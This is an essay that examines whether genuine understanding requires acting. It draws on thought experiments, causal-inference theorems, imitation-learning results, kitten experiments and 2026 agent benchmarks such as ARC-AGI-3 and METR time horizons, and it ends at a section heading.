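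The best-known precursor to Chalmers's pure thinker is a man floating in the air, whom the philosopher Avicenna described in the eleventh century. The man is created in an instant, fully grown, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would be sure that he existed, although he knew nothing of his body or of anything outside it. Chalmers notes that the floating man still has the capacity to see and may feel the position of his limbs, whereas a pure thinker, as Chalmers defines it, has never had any senses and can't form mental images.

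Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system like this that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems conceivable, and he holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

Such a thinker could even test its ideas. Suppose it suspects that multiplying the first few primes together and adding one always gives another prime. It calculates 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, then 31, 211 and 2,311, all of which are prime. But the next number is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The thinker has found out that it was wrong without observing or changing anything outside itself. Calculating may be a kind of action, but it isn't the kind that puts an animal in touch with its surroundings.

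Chalmers considers several reasons why a pure thinker might be impossible. One is that thinking might have a hidden nature, as gold does. Fool's gold looks like gold but has a different chemical make-up. Similarly, perhaps real thinking always depends on the senses, and the imagined machine only does something that resembles it, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and adds that a machine that schminked would in many ways be on a par with a person who thinks.

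He also finds no support for such a hidden nature in current theories of the mind. Various theories say that thought depends on sensory images, relations with the environment, tools, the body or movement. He finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on each of these things, but not that all do. Hilary Putnam's arguments, for example, make it plausible that nobody could think about water without some connection to water, but they give no reason to believe the same about the number two. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks that all human concepts are based on the senses, allows that AI systems might have concepts that aren't.

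Someone who believes thought requires senses may reply that Chalmers has only imagined a calculator. If we picture symbols changing inside a machine, we haven't yet pictured anyone judging that the symbols are true. This is hard to answer without a theory of judgment, which an appeal to what seems conceivable doesn't supply. Still, the burden seems to lie with the person who says such a thinker is impossible, because it's hard to say what seeing or moving would add to a proof about primes.

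It is much easier to say what sensing and acting would add to an understanding of carpentry than to an understanding of arithmetic. Chalmers chose arithmetic because it is the simplest case for him, and he thinks there are significant limits on what a being without senses could think about. Such a pure thinker might understand primes perfectly and have no idea what it is for wood to split. So Chalmers gives good reason to reject the claim that all understanding depends on acting, but he leaves open whether understanding the physical world does. He doesn't argue that language models think, and they aren't pure thinkers in his sense, since they have inputs and outputs.

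### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imagined creatures that perceive and think but cannot act, come closer to the passive systems in this dispute. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head", so on his view the inability to act isn't evidence that a creature lacks a mind. McGinn (2023), in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, similarly points out that people who become paralysed still have minds, and he thinks that a conscious being might never have moved and might have no disposition to move.

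A paralysed adult learned about the world while she could still move, so her case shows only that someone can keep an understanding without acting. The Weather Watchers are more of a challenge to Pezzulo, because they never could act. Suppose one of them lives beside the river in the town. It notices that the water rises some hours after dark clouds gather over the hills, and comes to expect this. One day the clouds gather, the river stays low, and it realises that it was wrong. If we can coherently imagine this, then a creature can have beliefs about the physical world and find mistakes in them without intervening on anything. (It might still struggle to tell the effect of the rain from that of the upstream sluice.)

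A defender of active inference could reply that the Weather Watchers do act, because they pay attention to the clouds and not to the grass. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* counts any control over how strongly the brain responds to different signals as active inference, as long as a policy guides it, and concludes that it may be impossible to stop all active inference in a person without making them unconscious. On this broad definition, the Weather Watchers are no longer a counterexample. But the requirement also becomes much easier for a machine to meet, since many language models contain a mechanism, called attention, that controls how strongly each part of the text affects the next word. A defender would then need to explain why this mechanism doesn't count as guided by a policy, and would no longer be relying on the difference between intervening and watching.

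### How such a mind could come about

Pezzulo and colleagues said that testing models by acting is essential to the *development* of genuine understanding. Imaginary cases are poor evidence about development because they usually leave it out. Avicenna's man comes into existence fully grown, and the description of the Weather Watchers already includes their ability to think. We can likewise imagine, without contradiction, a man who speaks fluent Portuguese without ever having heard or read a word of it, but this doesn't show that anyone could learn Portuguese that way.

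Chalmers himself thinks that a human born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. This fits well with Pezzulo's view, but it concerns sensing rather than acting. A child who could see and hear but had never been able to move would be better evidence about acting, though other people would still have talked to her, responded to her and moved her around.

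Evolution also gives us a reason to doubt that Weather Watchers would arise naturally. A brain uses a lot of energy, and natural selection can't favour good predictions that never affect what a creature does. The larva of a sea squirt swims until it attaches itself somewhere, then breaks down much of its nervous system. This suggests that thinking evolved to guide movement. But it tells us little about machines, because people will pay to run a passive predictor that gains nothing from its own predictions. The river forecaster, for example, has lasted because the town finds it useful.

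Suppose engineers train a robot carpenter by trial and error in a real workshop until it understands wood grain as well as any apprentice. They then copy its parameters into an identical robot that has never touched anything. If the first robot understands wood, it is hard to deny that the second does too, at least until it is given a kind of timber new to both. So a system can have an understanding that came from acting without having acted itself. A carpentry book also passes on what people learned by acting, but it leaves out much of what copied parameters would keep, and how much a reader can recover depends on what the carpenters wrote down.

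## What can be learned from data that others collected

Suppose the town has two flood lamps, one at the sluice and one at the bridge, and an hourly log of whether each is on. For twenty years the lamps have always matched. Perhaps the sluice lamp's circuit switches on the bridge lamp, or perhaps a float in the river, which isn't recorded in the log, switches on both. The log would be the same either way. But if an electrician lights the sluice lamp by hand, the bridge lamp will come on only if the first explanation is right. A program that has only the log can predict each lamp perfectly from the other, but it can't determine whether the bridge lamp will come on when the electrician lights the sluice lamp.

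Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this problem is normal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had sorted questions about causes into three layers, which he called seeing, doing and imagining. At the first layer, we ask how likely one thing is, given that we observe another. At the second, we ask how likely it would be if we caused the other ourselves. At the third, we ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any system of causes, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer some questions at the layers above it.

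"Almost" here means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. If some of the visible variables affect others, Bareinboim and colleagues can always construct a rival system in which a single hidden factor produces the same data and no visible variable affects another, as with the float and the lamps.

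Even the absence of a correlation settles little. In one of their examples, patients who took a drug and patients who didn't were equally likely to recover. This fits a drug that does nothing, but it also fits a population made up of four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Took the drug? | Recovered? | Would recover with the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
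| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the patients who took the drug, half recovered (kind D) and half did not (kind A). Of those who did not take it, half recovered (kind C) and half did not (kind B). But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, three quarters would recover, because it would also cure the patients of kind B.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to tasks in which one decision leads to another. For a given decision process, it constructs a second one that produces identical observations but responds differently when someone acts. Conversely, knowing what every action does would not tell us everything we could learn by watching. In the town, for example, we could know exactly what opening the sluice does to the river without knowing when the keeper opens it.

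Step 4 needs two qualifications. First, the theorem is about data without assumptions. A hydrologist who knows that sluices don't cause rain can rule out some explanations before she looks at any records, and with enough knowledge of this kind she can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention that nobody has made. Second, acting doesn't answer every question. If a patient took the drug and died, even a perfect trial usually can't show whether that patient would have lived without it. A system in an action loop can reach the second layer by acting, but it faces this same difficulty at the third.

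### Reports of other people's experiments

Pearl argued in 2018 that a machine learning system that only fits data stays at the first layer, whatever it optimises. But data that a system receives passively can still come from interventions. If the log contains the entry "Lit sluice lamp by hand at noon, bridge lamp stayed dark," a program that reads it learns the result of an experiment, although it touched neither lamp.

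In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) apply this to language models. Experimental results are still evidence about interventions when we read them in someone else's paper, and the internet contains many descriptions of what people tried and what happened, from laboratory reports to programmers' accounts of hunting for a bug. So the causal hierarchy theorem does not show that a passive first stage of training prevents a language model from learning about causes. Whether the model can learn about them depends on what is in the text.

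A critic can answer that such a model contains only the results of experiments that others have already done and described. Moritz Willig and colleagues argued this about language models, saying that they repeat the causal knowledge in their data and that we can't expect them to generalise. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested whether a learner could pick up, from recordings alone, a way of experimenting that would work on systems absent from the recordings, which repetition couldn't achieve. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook.

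### Learning to experiment by imitation

Their simplest task used five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal network, with new strengths and amounts of random noise. The player first had five turns for experiments, in each of which it could set one variable high or low and see what happened to the others. Then it found out which variable to maximize. An expert program played well by setting each variable in turn, working out the causal network and choosing the best action. The learner was a neural network that received recordings of the expert and adjusted its parameters to make the expert's choices more probable. It took no actions during training.

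In every training network, D had no effect on E, even through other variables. The researchers then let the learner act in networks where the main way to raise E ran through D. It had to discover this link from its own experiments, because none of the 1,277 possible shapes of training network contained it. The learner still earned close to the best possible reward. Its final choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of the simpler rules the researchers tested, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value or picking the variable with the strongest correlation.

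The learner had to intervene at test time. Lampinen and colleagues trained other versions that either had no turns for experiments or could use those turns only to watch the variables change on their own. Watching helped a little, but both versions did much worse than the original, even on the kinds of networks they had trained on. The successful learner was therefore passive during training but embedded in use. For this task, step 4 correctly requires a system to act to test its ideas, but it is wrong if it also requires the system to have learned by acting.

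The training data had to be varied. When the researchers cut the number of network shapes from 1,277 to 428, the learner performed worse on the new link. With only 195 shapes, it performed poorly and seemed to be memorising its examples.

A second version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode. A signal marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. Given combinations of five that it had never seen in training, the learner soon learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the rest alone. It had learned which experiments to do as well as how to use the results.

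Explanations mattered more in a harder task, where the learner saw images of a room containing several objects. In each episode, the player earned a reward for picking an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, but only one of these features counted. The player could experiment by changing objects with a magic wand, for instance making one the only square object and then picking it to see whether a reward followed. Learners did much better when training also required them to predict short explanations of each result, such as that shape was the feature that counted.

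A related test used recordings in which every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone couldn't show which feature mattered. Learners trained on explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations therefore supplied information that the recorded choices and rewards left out.

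Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the wand game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test was an episode in which the third did. Chinchilla could generalise to the third feature only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

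The model also had a good deal of help from the researchers, who tried ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. The order of the experiments also mattered. In one variant, the expert tested colour, then shape, then texture, and stopped as soon as it found the answer. When texture was the feature left out of the examples, no example contained two failed experiments in a row, and the model did drastically worse in the test.

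These are small, simple worlds, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. The expert was also nearly perfect, and somebody had to act to produce the recordings. Still, the learner found and used a causal link that none of its data contained. So the limits that Pezzulo and colleagues suspect in human-made data may not apply to what a system can find out after training, if it learned from its data how to experiment and is then able to do so.

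### Small mistakes that lead to larger ones

Imitation can fail badly even when the learner copies the expert almost perfectly. Suppose a program learns to steer a barge from recordings of a good pilot. The pilot keeps to the middle of the river, so the recordings contain almost nothing about steering near the bank. If the program drifts a little to one side, it reaches a position with fewer examples in the recordings, makes a bigger mistake and drifts further.

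Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the journey, and let ε be the program's average chance of departing from the pilot's choice at each step, measured on the pilot's own journeys. If each step can cost at most 1, the expected extra cost of letting the program steer can be as high as εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand and 50 steps, that comes to:

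0.001 × 50² = 2.5

To see where the square comes from, suppose all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 50 steps then allows a 5 per cent chance of error on that step and none afterwards. If that first error puts the barge somewhere from which every step goes wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.05 × 50, or 2.5.

In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger. The program steers, the pilot says what he would have done in each position that the program reaches, and training adds these corrections to the data. If the pilot could recover from any single mistake at a cost of about one step, the bound now grows only as εT:

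0.001 × 50 = 0.05

This is 50 times smaller, and the difference comes from an action loop during training, because the program's steering determines which corrections it gets. This supports step 4, but both figures are worst-case limits, and actual journeys may go much better. The pilot could also record some trips on which he deliberately drifts towards the bank and recovers. A program trained on those recordings would learn how to recover near the bank, even though its training was still passive.

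A language model runs a similar risk when it continues its own text. Training it on its own answers works somewhat like the pilot's corrections.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that would remain even if the program copied the expert exactly. In one example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program that doesn't know where the prize is watches many rounds and correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain it.

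When the program has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time in its records, so the program picks one at random. But in those records, the opened box always contained the prize. Once the program has chosen the left box, it therefore assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being there, although the real chance is one half.

The mistake is easy to see in the mathematics. Let θ be the box that contains the prize, and let a be the box that someone opens. When the expert chooses, the choice is a clue to θ:

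P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

When the program chooses without knowing θ, its choice is an intervention, written do(a), and its beliefs about θ should stay where they were:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

Ortega and colleagues also tried this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with a probability of 0.75 and each of the others with a probability of 0.25. The expert knows which is best but plays it with a probability of only 0.6, and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose a program imitates this expert and treats its own choices as if the expert had made them. Playing machine 3 then multiplies the odds it assigns to machine 3 being the best, relative to any given rival, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss divides those odds by 0.75/0.25, or 3. So after playing machine 3 and losing, the program assigns it twice the odds it did before.

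In one run, the program played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. Of the other two runs, one settled on machine 1 and the other mostly on machine 2. When the researchers made the program treat its own choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and by the end of all three runs it was playing machine 1 almost every time.

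Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to the signals an animal's brain uses to account for the animal's own movements. These signals may also explain why we can't tickle ourselves. The river forecaster works just as well without such signals, but a program trained the same way would need them as soon as someone let it act.

A language model may mistakenly treat text it wrote as if a well-informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering system that tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the system agrees, but the next time he asks, it says cheeseburgers again. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear, and large otherwise.

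The remedy again needs an expert during training. The program makes a choice, the expert reveals what he would have chosen, and training moves the program's predictions towards the expert's choice. This resembles DAgger but solves a different problem, which is confusion about who made a choice. More recordings of the expert can make a copy more exact, but they can't remove that confusion. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem when the expert's hidden knowledge influenced his choices.

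Imitation probably worked so well for Lampinen and colleagues because their expert started each episode without knowing the network of causes and discovered it through experiments that the learner could see, so nothing important was hidden. Ordinary text doesn't always include the information that guided a person's actions. A mechanic who writes "I changed the fuse and the pump started" may have checked the fuse because he heard a click. If he mentions the click, a model can learn when to change a fuse, but otherwise it may learn only that mechanics who change fuses tend to be right.

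### Kittens and concepts

The best-known evidence from animals is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For about three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum. Bars and chains linked it to a small gondola that carried the other kitten through the same movements, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided what looked like a steep drop, but those that had been carried did neither.

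The result has other possible explanations besides vision needing action to develop. The passengers could move their legs inside the gondola without changing what they saw, so they may have learned that their own movements didn't matter, which is worse than learning nothing. The tests also required the kittens to guide their movements by sight, which the passengers had never practised, so they may have perceived depth without being able to use it. In 1988, Richard Walk and two colleagues found that kittens which couldn't walk about still developed depth perception if they had interesting moving things to watch. They argued that the passengers had mainly lacked a reason to pay attention.

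The passenger kittens also caught up after about two days of running around in a lit room. Like the learner in the causal networks, they seem to have needed a chance to act, but not long practice at it. The experiment is good evidence that kittens normally learn to coordinate sight and movement by moving, but weaker evidence about whether a creature can learn what the world is like by watching.

In 2025, Xu and colleagues compared language models with people more directly by having several models rate about 4,400 words on the same scales people had used in earlier studies. The models' ratings closely matched people's for qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. The match was weaker for how much people experience a thing through the senses, and weakest for how much they experience it through movements of the hands, feet or mouth. Models that had also been trained on images matched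 people more closely on ratings related to vision.

We would expect this pattern if text leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies. But training on images is also passive, so the improvement on vision came from another kind of data, without any acting. It is unclear how much recordings of touch and movement would narrow the remaining gap. Ratings are also an indirect test of what a model has learned. A person rating how much she experiences a flower through her hands can draw on her own experience, whereas a model has to estimate what people would say. A model could estimate these ratings badly and still correctly predict that squeezing a tulip will crush it.

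### What a competent system must know

The experiments above test what a system can do after learning in a particular way. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead derive what a system must have learned, given what it can do. They prove that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out from its choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each result.

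The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a pump has a 0.7 probability of starting each time someone switches it on, and an agent will try it ten times. The agent must first press a red button to aim for at most k starts, or a blue button to aim for more than k. When k is 6, the probability of more than six starts is 0.65, so a competent agent presses blue. When k is 7, the probability of at most seven starts is 0.62, so it presses red. The change from blue to red as k goes from 6 to 7 shows that the agent's choices reflect a probability of about 0.7, even if nothing inside it looks like a table of probabilities.

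Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow the agent to fall short of the best possible success rate by up to a fraction δ. If P is the true probability of a result and n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the next step need not contain a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any of the probabilities from its choices.

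The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules stay the same, and that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to partially observable worlds. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a success rate above half the best possible, and the recovered model is less accurate.

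None of this requires the agent to have learned its model by acting. In their experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in a world with 20 states. The agents hadn't chosen those actions, but those trained on longer records could still reach longer goals and had more accurate internal models. Records of random actions are especially informative because the actions weren't chosen using information missing from the records. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows anything in a richer sense.

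An agent that can pursue many goals in one unchanging world may still not understand what would happen if that world changed. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that makes near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without first experimenting on the patients, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

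The proof makes demanding assumptions, namely that the system can cope with changes to every relevant variable and knows which change has occurred. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment they are about, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. The restriction is useful for the dispute about passive systems because the river forecaster's predictions don't affect the river.

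Suppose the keeper has always opened the sluice when it rained, and the council now welds it shut and tells the forecasting program. To predict the next flood, the program has to know how much of each past rise came from the rain and how much from the sluice. If it could forecast accurately after this change and every other, we could work out from its forecasts alone how rain, sluice and river affect one another. But by the causal hierarchy theorem, the records alone can't determine those effects. So no training method that uses only those records, with no further assumptions, could guarantee accurate forecasts after every such change.

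This does limit what the forecaster can learn, but the limit comes from what the records contain, not from who collected them. If the keeper had once been ill for a month and left the sluice shut through several storms, the twenty years of records would show roughly what the rain does on its own.

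## Data-trained models that are given the means to act

A language model that has only learned to predict text produces an answer and stops. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves himself. They list five additions that developers use to help a model carry out longer tasks: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and several models working together.

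Suppose a householder asks a model with all five to find out why her cellar keeps flooding. It writes a plan to check the pump, then the pipes, then the river. It sends a command that runs the pump, and the next sensor reading comes back as text. It saves a note that the sump refilled within minutes in dry weather, so the result is still available hundreds of readings later. When prompted to look for mistakes, it drops its first idea, that rain was getting in. A second model reads the notes and suggests other explanations.

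Only the tools connect the model to the cellar. A plan or a self-evaluation changes what the model reads next, but only by adding the model's own words. Once the model can run the pump with a command, what it reads also depends on what happens to the water, and memory lets an early result affect a much later command.

Barandiaran and Almendros doubted how well this would work in practice. In a conversation, the user can ignore a wrong answer, but when a model works alone, one mistake can spoil everything after it. They imagine a system that bakes with 98 per cent accuracy and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 50 steps and the chance of getting each one right is 0.98, the chance of making no mistakes is:

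0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the model corrects half of its mistakes as it goes, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes rises to 0.61. When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, such systems scored far below people on tests that required them to act.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a new test of general intelligence for AI, in which players have to learn by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that each show the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and let the player press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to try things, see what changes, work out the aim and then plan how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

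The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for that level is:

min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. A system that tries everything therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually succeeds. When the Foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

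The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the best score was 30.16 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from 3 September, which differ in how much of its earlier thinking the model could keep:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
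| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with its maker's memory features | September | 99.9% |

With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Brute-force methods still needed many more, but models that worked out how a game operated then generally played it about as efficiently as people.

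The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game. Barandiaran and Almendros had suggested that such systems make up for their lack of purpose with redundancy, by producing and rating huge numbers of plans. The cost fits that description because Astra did a great deal of computing, but the number of actions doesn't, because Astra did very little trial and error in the games themselves.

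### What memory adds

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company changed the harness. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. OpenAI's changes kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

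OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra show the same effect. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra's score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent when it could use its maker's memory features. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as a fair way to compare models from different companies. That is reasonable, but a low score under that set-up may reflect poor memory more than an inability to learn.

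These results complicate Sutton's objection that nothing in a language model changes when something unexpected happens. A model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, but the result of one turn can still change what it does in the next if the harness keeps a record. Sutton could answer that the record helps the model act without the model itself learning anything, since it starts the next game with the same parameters it had before the first.

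Giving a model memory and tools does not guarantee that it will perform well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system with memory and code tools that scored only 5.2 per cent on the public games in May. Another entry, in which six model roles shared files and a common model of each game, scored 38.1 per cent, according to its makers. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built by hand, but it still scored zero on a different game with the same harness. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only the first game.

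Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that memory, tools and planning don't add up to agency unless something organises them. He imagines an assistant that detects a critical warning at its user's workplace, messages about a school event and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. If it interrupts her for all three, it has failed to judge which of them matters. The paper reports no experiments, but it identifies an ability that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. It is always the player's turn in those games, so the player never has to decide when to act.

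### Tasks that take people hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. It records how long skilled people take over each task and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The estimate comes from a curve of roughly this form, where t is the time people take, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

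P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

With a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.8, for example, a model would still fail about one half-hour task in six.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in March it corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to a fifth. The horizon measures how long tasks would take people, so a horizon of 214 minutes doesn't mean that a model can work alone for that long.

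METR found in 2025 that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback. A computer can check the results of most of METR's tasks, whereas someone trying to fix a damp cellar may not know for months whether she has succeeded. Even so, time horizons this long are hard to reconcile with the worry that errors must pile up until a long task fails. Models seem to be making fewer mistakes, correcting more of them, or both.

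### How far a model uses its abilities for a goal

A high score doesn't show how consistently a model pursues a goal, since a capable system might do well without trying very hard. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a more exact version of Dennett's idea. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

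Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The gain from supposing that it wants cheese is:

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal that its outputs can't affect. The river forecaster therefore scores 0 for keeping the river low, however good its predictions are, although it could still score well for accuracy. The researchers tried the measure in a small simulated world, not on language models.

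In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. The tasks required the models to gather information, think carefully and carry out a plan. The researchers used separate subtasks to measure how well each model could do each part. From these results they worked out what the model would achieve on the full task if it used all its ability, and compared this with what it did achieve. A model might, for instance, measure blocks carefully when measuring is the whole task, but take too few measurements when it also has to build a tower.

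Suppose random choices would score 20 points, a model's abilities would allow it 80, and it actually gets 65. It has then gained 45 of the 60 points its abilities allowed above chance, or 75 per cent. Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short of full use of their abilities, that a model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and that prompts urging models to try harder made only a moderate difference. These models are older than those with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the shortfall may have changed. The researchers also chose the goal in every task, so the results show how far a model pursues an assigned goal, not whether it has its own.

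### What the results do and don't settle

Astra has no metabolism and doesn't maintain itself, yet it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most successful human players needed. If "adaptive" means coping well with new circumstances, this is strong evidence that adaptive behaviour doesn't require a living body. It also counts against Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't deal with ill-defined situations, since players start these games without knowing the aim.

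Jaeger could reply that the underlying games are well defined. Their rules are deterministic, each level has a fixed winning condition, and nothing moves until the player does. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. There is less evidence from physical settings. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Such a robot has a body, though not a living one, and sorting parts is a narrower task than looking after a house.

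Astra did something like what Pezzulo and colleagues ask of an agent. In a separate set-up that let it write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. It therefore built a model and tested it by acting. Whether this is genuine understanding depends on what else understanding requires, but a lack of such testing is no longer a reason to deny it.

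None of this shows that passive training is enough. The systems act when they play, and developers now train leading models by reinforcement as well as on text. *ARC-AGI-3* says that models that lack the newer ability to reason at length still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that don't require acting. It gives no recent figures, but it suggests that the later stages of training matter a good deal. The Decoder names reinforcement learning and specially labelled data as plausible causes of Opus 5's gain, which Anthropic hasn't explained.

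Developers may also have trained models on games much like those in the test. The Foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or design. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ considerably from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train a large model only on text and recordings and then let it play. Lampinen and colleagues' small learner passed a test like this, but in a far simpler world.

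The scores are even weaker evidence about whose goals the models pursue. *ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as drawing partly on a player's "intrinsic drive", but its instructions to every model include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The Foundation gave the models the goal of winning, and they had to discover what winning consisted of. A human player gets the same goal in much the same way, but she can also decide that the game is boring and stop playing.

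Ferreira classifies advanced agents by whether they act for someone who can withdraw the authority they gave it. A coding assistant acts for a developer, so he calls its agency delegated. A program that learns a game by playing against itself acts for nobody, so he calls it autonomous, even if its goals came from outside. This classification is useful for deciding who should answer for a system's behaviour, but it doesn't help with step 2, because someone can own or authorise a system whether or not anything matters to it.

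In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute it to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. They warn that a company can escape blame by persuading the public that its model acted on its own. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent". But the model's action counts would be the same whatever anyone called it, so an account of attribution can't explain them.

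### Whether capable systems could stay passive

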